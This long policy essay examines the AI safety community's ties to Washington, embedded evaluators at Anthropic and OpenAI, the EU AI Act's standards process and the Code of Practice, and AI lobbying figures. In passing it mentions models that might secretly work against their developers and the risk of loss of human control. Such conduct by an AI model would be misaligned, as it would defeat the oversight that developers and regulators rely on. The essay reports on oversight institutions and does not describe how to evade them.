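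## The AI safety community as insiders

Many of the specialists who test frontier models belong to the AI safety community, a group of researchers, non-profits and funders who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Much of the community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to decide how to do the most good.

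The AI safety community's best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico described the foundation's ties to the labs in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had put his own money into Anthropic in 2021. One of the foundation's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.

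The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Personal and financial ties this close fit the first sign of a monopoly, closed membership. They don't show that the community decided anything.

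### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay people's salaries while they work for the government.

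Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows funded by this money. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who hosted the closed Senate forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs from the first forum show at least two fellows in the room. Blumenthal, who had just proposed that the government license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came to Congress directly from OpenAI.

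Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because fellows could draft laws that affect companies their funder has ties to. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended the first forum, worried that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation, and that licences would protect the few companies able to get them.

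Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. However, an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that applicants need not hold any particular view.

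Politico learned of the fellow's job at OpenAI from his biography on Horizon's own website. Fortune (2023) therefore seems to overstate the case when it summarises Politico's story as an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

The fellows' effect is much harder to show. Politico did not trace any provision of a bill to one of them. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Congress never passed that plan, and the forum hosts mainly asked for research money in their roadmap.

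The fellows also don't seem to have used Congress as a route to jobs at the labs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and was arguing for more funding for Horizon, so it had a reason to present the programme favourably.

### RAND and the Biden order

The evidence is stronger for RAND, a think tank that does a lot of research for the federal government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

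In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he made that request because the plan wasn't final.

That December, Politico reported that RAND had also helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, including its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. The story relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to the summary on Best of AI. RAND replied that it exists to do research and share it, as quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

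Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded details in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is highly partisan and treats AI safety as part of a campaign to censor conservatives, but it sets out what the two sides disputed. Before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping with it. A spokesperson later said that RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

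People with ties to the labs helped write federal AI policy, though the extent of their help is disputed. It is less clear that the labs gained. The reporting rule put duties on them, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and leave small ones alone. That is a fair defence of a reporting rule that applies only to the largest models, but a weaker defence of licensing, because a start-up refused a licence could never build a large model. The labs also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

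The Washington Examiner describes an earlier case in which Matheny, while in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the think tank almost entirely with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

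### What survived the change of president

Most of this influence depended on a sympathetic president. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the reporting requirement, and his administration rescinded a rule restricting chip exports. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent, but Congress passed no such law.

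By May 2026 Trump's officials were reviving one of the community's ideas, government review of powerful models before release, which they had once mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Around the same time they were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. The people who had promoted the idea under Biden did not get their old positions back. The safety non-profits do not appear in reports of that summer's White House talks, and Collin Burns had already lost his post at CAISSI within days. These events fit presidential control of AI policy better than a monopoly held by insiders.

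### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic chose METR, a safety non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, and announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the work had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six.

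A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Three of the arrangements are public in some detail.

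| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Training, testing and internal use, within set limits |
| What the lab may withhold | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
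| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether the lab made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions | The conditions and limits of its work |

Transluce gave its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce controls what its report says, and an OpenAI board committee will receive the full version. But Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the deal was OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain its limits in public.

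Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and METR's first results showed that this matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of the risks of using AI to automate its own research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which an evaluator that deferred to Anthropic would probably not have published.

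METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

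A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's UK head, declined to provide the unredacted report in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and she accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. She did not offer the committee a confidential copy in the letter, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had offered one to the Joint Committee in 1956.

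Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have more authority because a bank can't send them home. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, only powers that Anthropic can revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

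OpenAI's arrangements are weaker still. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the deals but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise.

The evaluators had raised some of these concerns themselves. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on the labs' decisions. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its deal with the consulting firm, also acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

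These evaluators look like part of a closed technical venue because the labs choose them, a few organisations get access, and METR works at both companies. But the labs still decide what to build and when to release it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Lab employees who work on safety depend on the companies even more directly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

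The three researchers dispute this, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

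Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI either punished staff for dealing with an evaluator it signed an agreement with five weeks later, as Korbak's account implies, or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, as its own account does. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Evaluations can depend on those conversations, and METR relied partly on staff interviews at Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors include a section on discussions with employees, so the company evidently saw a need for rules.

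The three took their dispute to the press, so the episode is better evidence of the labs' power over safety researchers than of a circle that settles its disputes privately.

### Does safety work help labs avoid regulation?

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety techniques to influence the law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. People can arrange their conduct so that the law doesn't apply to them, or they can try to change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge think that testing models for dangerous abilities can be a way of trying to change the law.

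On their account, a lab promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model reaches a certain level of ability. It presents the tests as rigorous enough to make the promise credible. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the lab points out that the science of testing is still young, so government should fund more research first. The research makes the tests look more respectable, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary promises. Grants from the labs to academics and partnerships with government institutes strengthen that case further.

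Yew and Judge's best example is Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. He wrote that the youth of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the federal government something similar in 2023. They also compare evaluators to the credit rating agencies, which had reason to favor the banks that paid them.

They do not claim that the tests protect no one, or that companies are insincere. But they show only that companies made this argument, not that it stopped a law. The science of testing was also young in 2024, so a company could have made the argument honestly. The comparison with rating agencies fits Accenture better than METR or Transluce, which take no fees from the labs they assess, though they need the labs' permission to assess them again.

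One could also reply, from the history of SB 1047, that safety groups back laws the labs oppose. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and California's governor vetoed it. This is good evidence that the safety community isn't a front for the industry, but it does not fully answer Yew and Judge, because a company can use safety research as a reason for delay whatever the researchers want. Anthropic has also moved away from its 2024 position. According to White, by December 2026 Amodei was proposing principles for safety legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

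In 2023 critics feared that the safety community would bring in licences that entrenched the big labs. Yew and Judge fear that safety work will help the labs escape binding rules altogether. Federal policy so far fits the second fear better, since Congress has created no licences and passed no broad law on frontier AI.

### A divided community

Some people in the safety community work with the labs, some try to constrain them, and some do both. METR and Apollo Research have a recognised place inside the labs, on terms the labs set. The groups that campaign for binding law are closer to rivals of the labs, and in the 2026 midterm elections some of them spent money against funds backed by AI investors. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending partly to political divisions within the AI industry.

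Some of the research on how labs influence policy also comes from the AI safety community. Wei, the lead author of the interview study, was a fellow at RAND, and the study's questions did not cover RAND's own influence.

The AI safety community's clearest federal success, the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order on AI, lasted less than fifteen months, which suggests that the community is not a full partner in a policy monopoly.

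## Who writes the technical standards

When it hired Accenture as an evaluator, Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of work had no standards. The European Union has ordered standards for many other kinds of AI, and a company that follows one of them can gain legal protection. Private committees write these standards, mostly out of public view, so a closed circle could plausibly exist there.

### How a standard gains legal force

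The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts heavy duties on companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. These companies must, for example, manage each system's risks and check its data, but legislators left the details to standards bodies. The process has four steps.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to cover ten aspects of AI.
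2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. The public can comment on the draft, and then the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the matching part of the Act, which is known as the presumption of conformity. The Act requires a firm that sells hiring software, for instance, to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. If the firm follows the cited standard, a regulator who finds its procedures inadequate has to overcome the presumption. The firm can ignore the standard, but then it has to show by other means that its procedures meet the Act's requirements. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate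 Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that most sellers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The European Commission argues that this applies only once a standard appears in the Official Journal. On that view, CEN and CENELEC can keep drafts and minutes private while the experts are still deciding what to write.

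### Who can join and who can vote

An expert joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Members usually pay the national body a fee and cover their own travel. A multinational can join in every country where it has a branch, so it can put several employees on the committee through different delegations.

In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and try to reach consensus. Only the national bodies vote on the drafts, and larger countries' votes count for more. EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, but they have no vote. The EU pays each of them an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year, which has to cover their work on standards of every kind. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months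 just to get access to the documents.

JTC 21 borrows from an international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the world's two main standards organisations set up in 2017. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, runs the American counterpart, a consortium that started in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including labs, universities, banks and advocacy groups.

| Body | Who can join | What it costs | Who decides |
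|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts from national standards bodies | National fees, travel and staff time | National bodies, by weighted vote |
| SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies worldwide | National fees, travel and staff time | National bodies, with one vote each |
| NIST's AI consortium | Organisations that sign a research agreement with NIST | Mainly the expertise, data or tools they contribute | NIST |

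NIST's consortium is the easiest of the three to join, but its members advise NIST and do not vote on binding rules. No federal AI law presumes that a company complies if it follows NIST's guidance.

### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members. In their code of conduct, they also instruct participants not to reveal other participants' identities or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from conference pages and other posts. It found 143 people and sorted them by employer.

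| Employer | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory reaches its headline figure of 55 percent by adding consultancies to corporations. One reason to combine them is that consultants do not have to name their clients. Some of its sources said that large companies pay consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. But it could not show whom each of the 24 consultants represented.

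The sample is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200, so the search missed at least a quarter of the members. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who listed their membership online, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs.

The Commission accepted in that reply that industry supplied most of the members and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. But thirteen months later it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent its members in March 2025.

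These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because some consultants probably called themselves independent. Without the consultancies, Corporate Europe Observatory's industry share falls to 38 percent and everyone else becomes the majority. Outsiders can't check how consultants described themselves, because the questionnaire's results are on a members-only website and the Commission gave no response rate.

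Frontier labs barely appear in either version. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if Microsoft and Amazon count as frontier labs alongside Google, labs supplied only about 7 of the 143 people, or 5 percent. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, in fields ranging from telecoms to medical devices, and most of these companies had one representative.

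Counting participants probably understates the influence of the largest companies. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert watched people from seven countries make very similar points, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". A member of one national committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

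Some important posts went to other people, though. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations without a vote, runs the working group on risk and quality management. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* identifies Davenport, a university academic, as the convenor of the group on data and bias. A trade unionist has led the group on widening participation since it began.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, asking that the committee follow the transparency rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules forbid conflicts of interest, so they would exclude every company that makes AI and deprive the committee of expertise. That is a fair objection to adopting all the rules, but a weak one to publishing members' employers. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25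 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but she encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

### A dispute over the meaning of risk

Large companies have a stronger position in SC 42. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's study, a Huawei vice president chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. This matters in Europe because CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that fit European law. In 2023, 35 percent of CEN's standards and 81 percent of CENELEC's were direct copies of international ones.

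The main test was ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the editor for the corresponding work in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the Act's rules on quality management.

But the two texts defined risk differently. In the international standard, risk is mainly a danger to the organisation, while the Act covers dangers to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the first definition could weigh harm to the public against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and keep only what fitted. The dispute held up the work for more than a year.

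This is the best-documented clash between large companies and public officials in JTC 21. The companies did not get what they wanted, but they kept the advantage of having written the first draft. More than a third of the standards in progress in late 2024 closely resembled international ones.

### How late standards delayed the Act

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August. In October, CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to let a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The change meant that fewer people would draft the standards, and the law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus.

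Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, before companies had any standards to follow. A few weeks before that date, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. In the preamble, legislators blamed late standards and guidance, and governments that had been slow to set up national authorities.

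The first standard came out in October 2026. It covers quality management and was the subject of the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

Companies that sell hiring or education software gained sixteen months, but there is little evidence that large companies dragged out the work on purpose, as some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected. The Commission had requested the standards before the Act was final, so the experts began without a settled law. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. A committee of over 200 people from competing firms and national bodies could produce those problems without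 anyone intending a delay.

The delay also did little to help the labs as makers of frontier models, because the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Instead, a Code of Practice sets out how the companies that make these models can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models, so it is the part of European rule-writing closest to frontier AI.

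The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code and lead its four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission says nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

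In each round, participants could send written comments, ask the experts questions and answer the experts' questions in online polls. The first draft drew 354 written submissions. The companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round. The European Commission justified this by calling the companies the Code's "main addressees" and promised to share the minutes with everyone else.

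Campaigners thought the companies had far too much access. Corporate Europe Observatory and a German group, LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules, as Euronews (2025) reported in April. In June the two groups prepared a second complaint, about conflicts of interest among the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, according to Euronews (2025). That month Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

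Industry groups had the opposite complaint, that the Code was too restrictive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The American government also wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code.

The drafts give some support to the campaigners. Early versions listed large-scale discrimination among the dangers that every maker of a powerful model had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional. The final Code requires companies to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for others, including threats to fundamental rights. The final Code has 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft, partly because the experts merged some of them.

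Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, but that "model providers obtained important concessions". The comparison shows that the text moved partly in the companies' direction, but not how much of this came from the workshops, because the companies also commented in writing and had Washington's support.

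About two dozen organisations had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that signs the code of practice gets a recognised way of showing the AI Office how it complies, but legislators confirmed in the Omnibus that it does not get the presumption of conformity. Meta, which did not sign, still has to obey the Act and explain its own methods. The labs helped to write the code, but none of them can dismiss the AI Office, which has been able since August 2026 to fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models.

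### The labs' own forum

The labs have also written guidance without government involvement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after making their voluntary commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build frontier models can be members, so universities, unions and campaign groups can contribute at most as outside experts.

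The Forum publishes advice on topics such as testing models for biological risks and what a company's safety framework should contain. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It cannot punish members that ignore its advice, and no law gives that advice the force of a cited European standard.

Its work can still reach the law indirectly. Under the Code of Practice, a company must state in a safety framework which risks it will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Several labs had published such frameworks before work on the Code began. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, noticed the same thing in JTC 21, where a company that already has an internal policy can "set the frame". A congressional staffer had warned Wei and colleagues about this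 in 2024. But regulators often start from existing practice because they have nothing else, and the labs had more experience testing frontier models than anybody in Brussels.

Trump's accord of September 2026 also leaves further standards to the companies that signed it.

### A closed room with several doors

Standards work is fairly closed in practice, though the rules let many people in. An outsider needs a national body's backing, money for travel and a lot of patience. A small core does most of the writing. Few of the people in that core come from frontier labs at JTC 21, whereas all of them do at the Frontier Model Forum.

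AI standard-setting also has something like a favourable policy image. The Atomic Energy Commission's supporters presented reactors as a matter for experts, and companies describe AI standards in much the same way. Shrishak thinks the companies have been "really successful in turning a social issue into a technical one". Unions and consumer groups on the committee openly dispute this description, and even its chair in 2024, Sebastian Hallensleben, complained that process standards make results harder to enforce.

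Public attention is low. JTC 21's participation group puts out a newsletter to interest people in its work. In early 2026, the newsletter had about 500 subscribers.

But the committee does not control its venue. The Commission decides which standards to request and whether to accept them, and it can write its own specifications if the standards fail. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. When JTC 21 was late, legislators changed the law in response. Only Congress as a whole had comparable power over the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Only one standard is finished, so there is little record by which to judge stability.

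The writing of technical standards looks most like the account in which specialists work in closed venues while politicians fight in the open. That account applies to two fairly separate groups. JTC 21's standards mostly cover ordinary AI products, such as hiring software and medical devices, whose makers may use a frontier model but seldom build one. The Code of Practice covers frontier models in Europe. The labs, a few specialists and the AI Office worked closely together on it, though the drafts were public and about a thousand people commented.

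If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models, those standards would carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. That would give OpenAI and Anthropic a much better reason to send people to JTC 21.

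## Lobbying disclosures and election spending

American law requires lobbyists to disclose their names, whereas European standards bodies keep the names of their AI experts private. Groups that spend money to elect or defeat candidates for Congress must also report that spending. Money is therefore one of the easiest parts of AI policy to count, though the totals vary considerably depending on who compiles them.

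### What a lobbying report contains

Every three months, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists report who lobbied, for which client, on what subjects and at what cost. They also list the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted. Anthropic, for instance, reported spending nearly $2 million in the spring of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

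Lobbyists do not have to name the officials they met or reveal what they asked for. A company reports one total for its lobbying spending each quarter, so readers can only estimate how much went on AI. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying generally don't have to register, so a chief executive can meet the president without being listed as a lobbyist. The reports also leave out state lobbying and grants to universities.

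Lobbying totals are tricky to add up because a company's own figure is supposed to include what it paid outside firms, and those firms report the same money as income. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* avoids counting it twice by taking the larger of the two figures for each organisation, which gives $5.33 billion for all federal lobbying in 2025.

### Lobbyists, clients or dollars

The most detailed count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the House's lobbying reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent, had worked on these subjects at least once. That was 168 percent more than in 2022.

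| Year | AI lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist–client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

The last column counts a lobbyist once for each client, so someone with five AI clients counts five times. That count grew by 265 percent in three years, and the number of clients grew by 237 percent. New lobbyists started working on AI, and existing ones took on more AI clients.

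A quarter of all lobbyists worked on AI, but it brought in less than 5 percent of lobbying firms' income. The firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. LegiList puts their total fees at $2.81 billion. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different compilers, but it suggests that for many of the 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI, it was one of many issues.

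Software and services companies were the largest group of clients, with 1,448 lobbyists. This is 24 percent of all 6,110 lobbyist–client pairs. Tanglis and O'Grady describe it as 30 percent of AI lobbyists because they calculate the share from corporate clients' pairs only. Meta and Google aren't in this group because the industry classification puts them under media and entertainment, alongside Netflix and News Corp.

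Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. The thirty clients with the most lobbyists were all businesses or business groups, led by the US Chamber of Commerce with 91, Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Industry was far less dominant at AI hearings in the same year, where it supplied 37 percent of the witnesses.

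But the disclosures do not show a small circle. The five clients with the most lobbyists had only 5 percent of the pairs between them, and the number of clients more than tripled in three years. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the thirty-one largest clients, which include a hospital association and Walmart. The hospitals probably want quite different things from an AI law than a lab does, and they may have no interest in frontier models. Nobody can tell from a keyword search how many of the 3,570 worked on frontier AI.

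The search also misses some lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been working on data centres. But the search could overstate the growth if lobbyists have begun to write "AI" beside work they were already doing.

### What the companies spend

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly lobbied in 2023. PowerMap (2026), an unsigned website that compiles federal filings, gives both companies' totals for 2023 and 2024. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports the *Financial Times*'s figures for early 2026, and Quartz (2026) gives Anthropic's total for 2025.

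| Company | Before 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 in 2023; $1.76 million in 2024; a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025 | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 in 2023; $720,000 in 2024; $3.1 million in 2025 | $3.53 million |
| Google | Roughly $13 million a year | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | Roughly $10 million a year | About $5 million |

The earlier figures for Google and Microsoft are approximate, because digi.no reports only that both companies kept spending at about their usual rate. The small sums are also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's first-year lobbying spending at $210,000.

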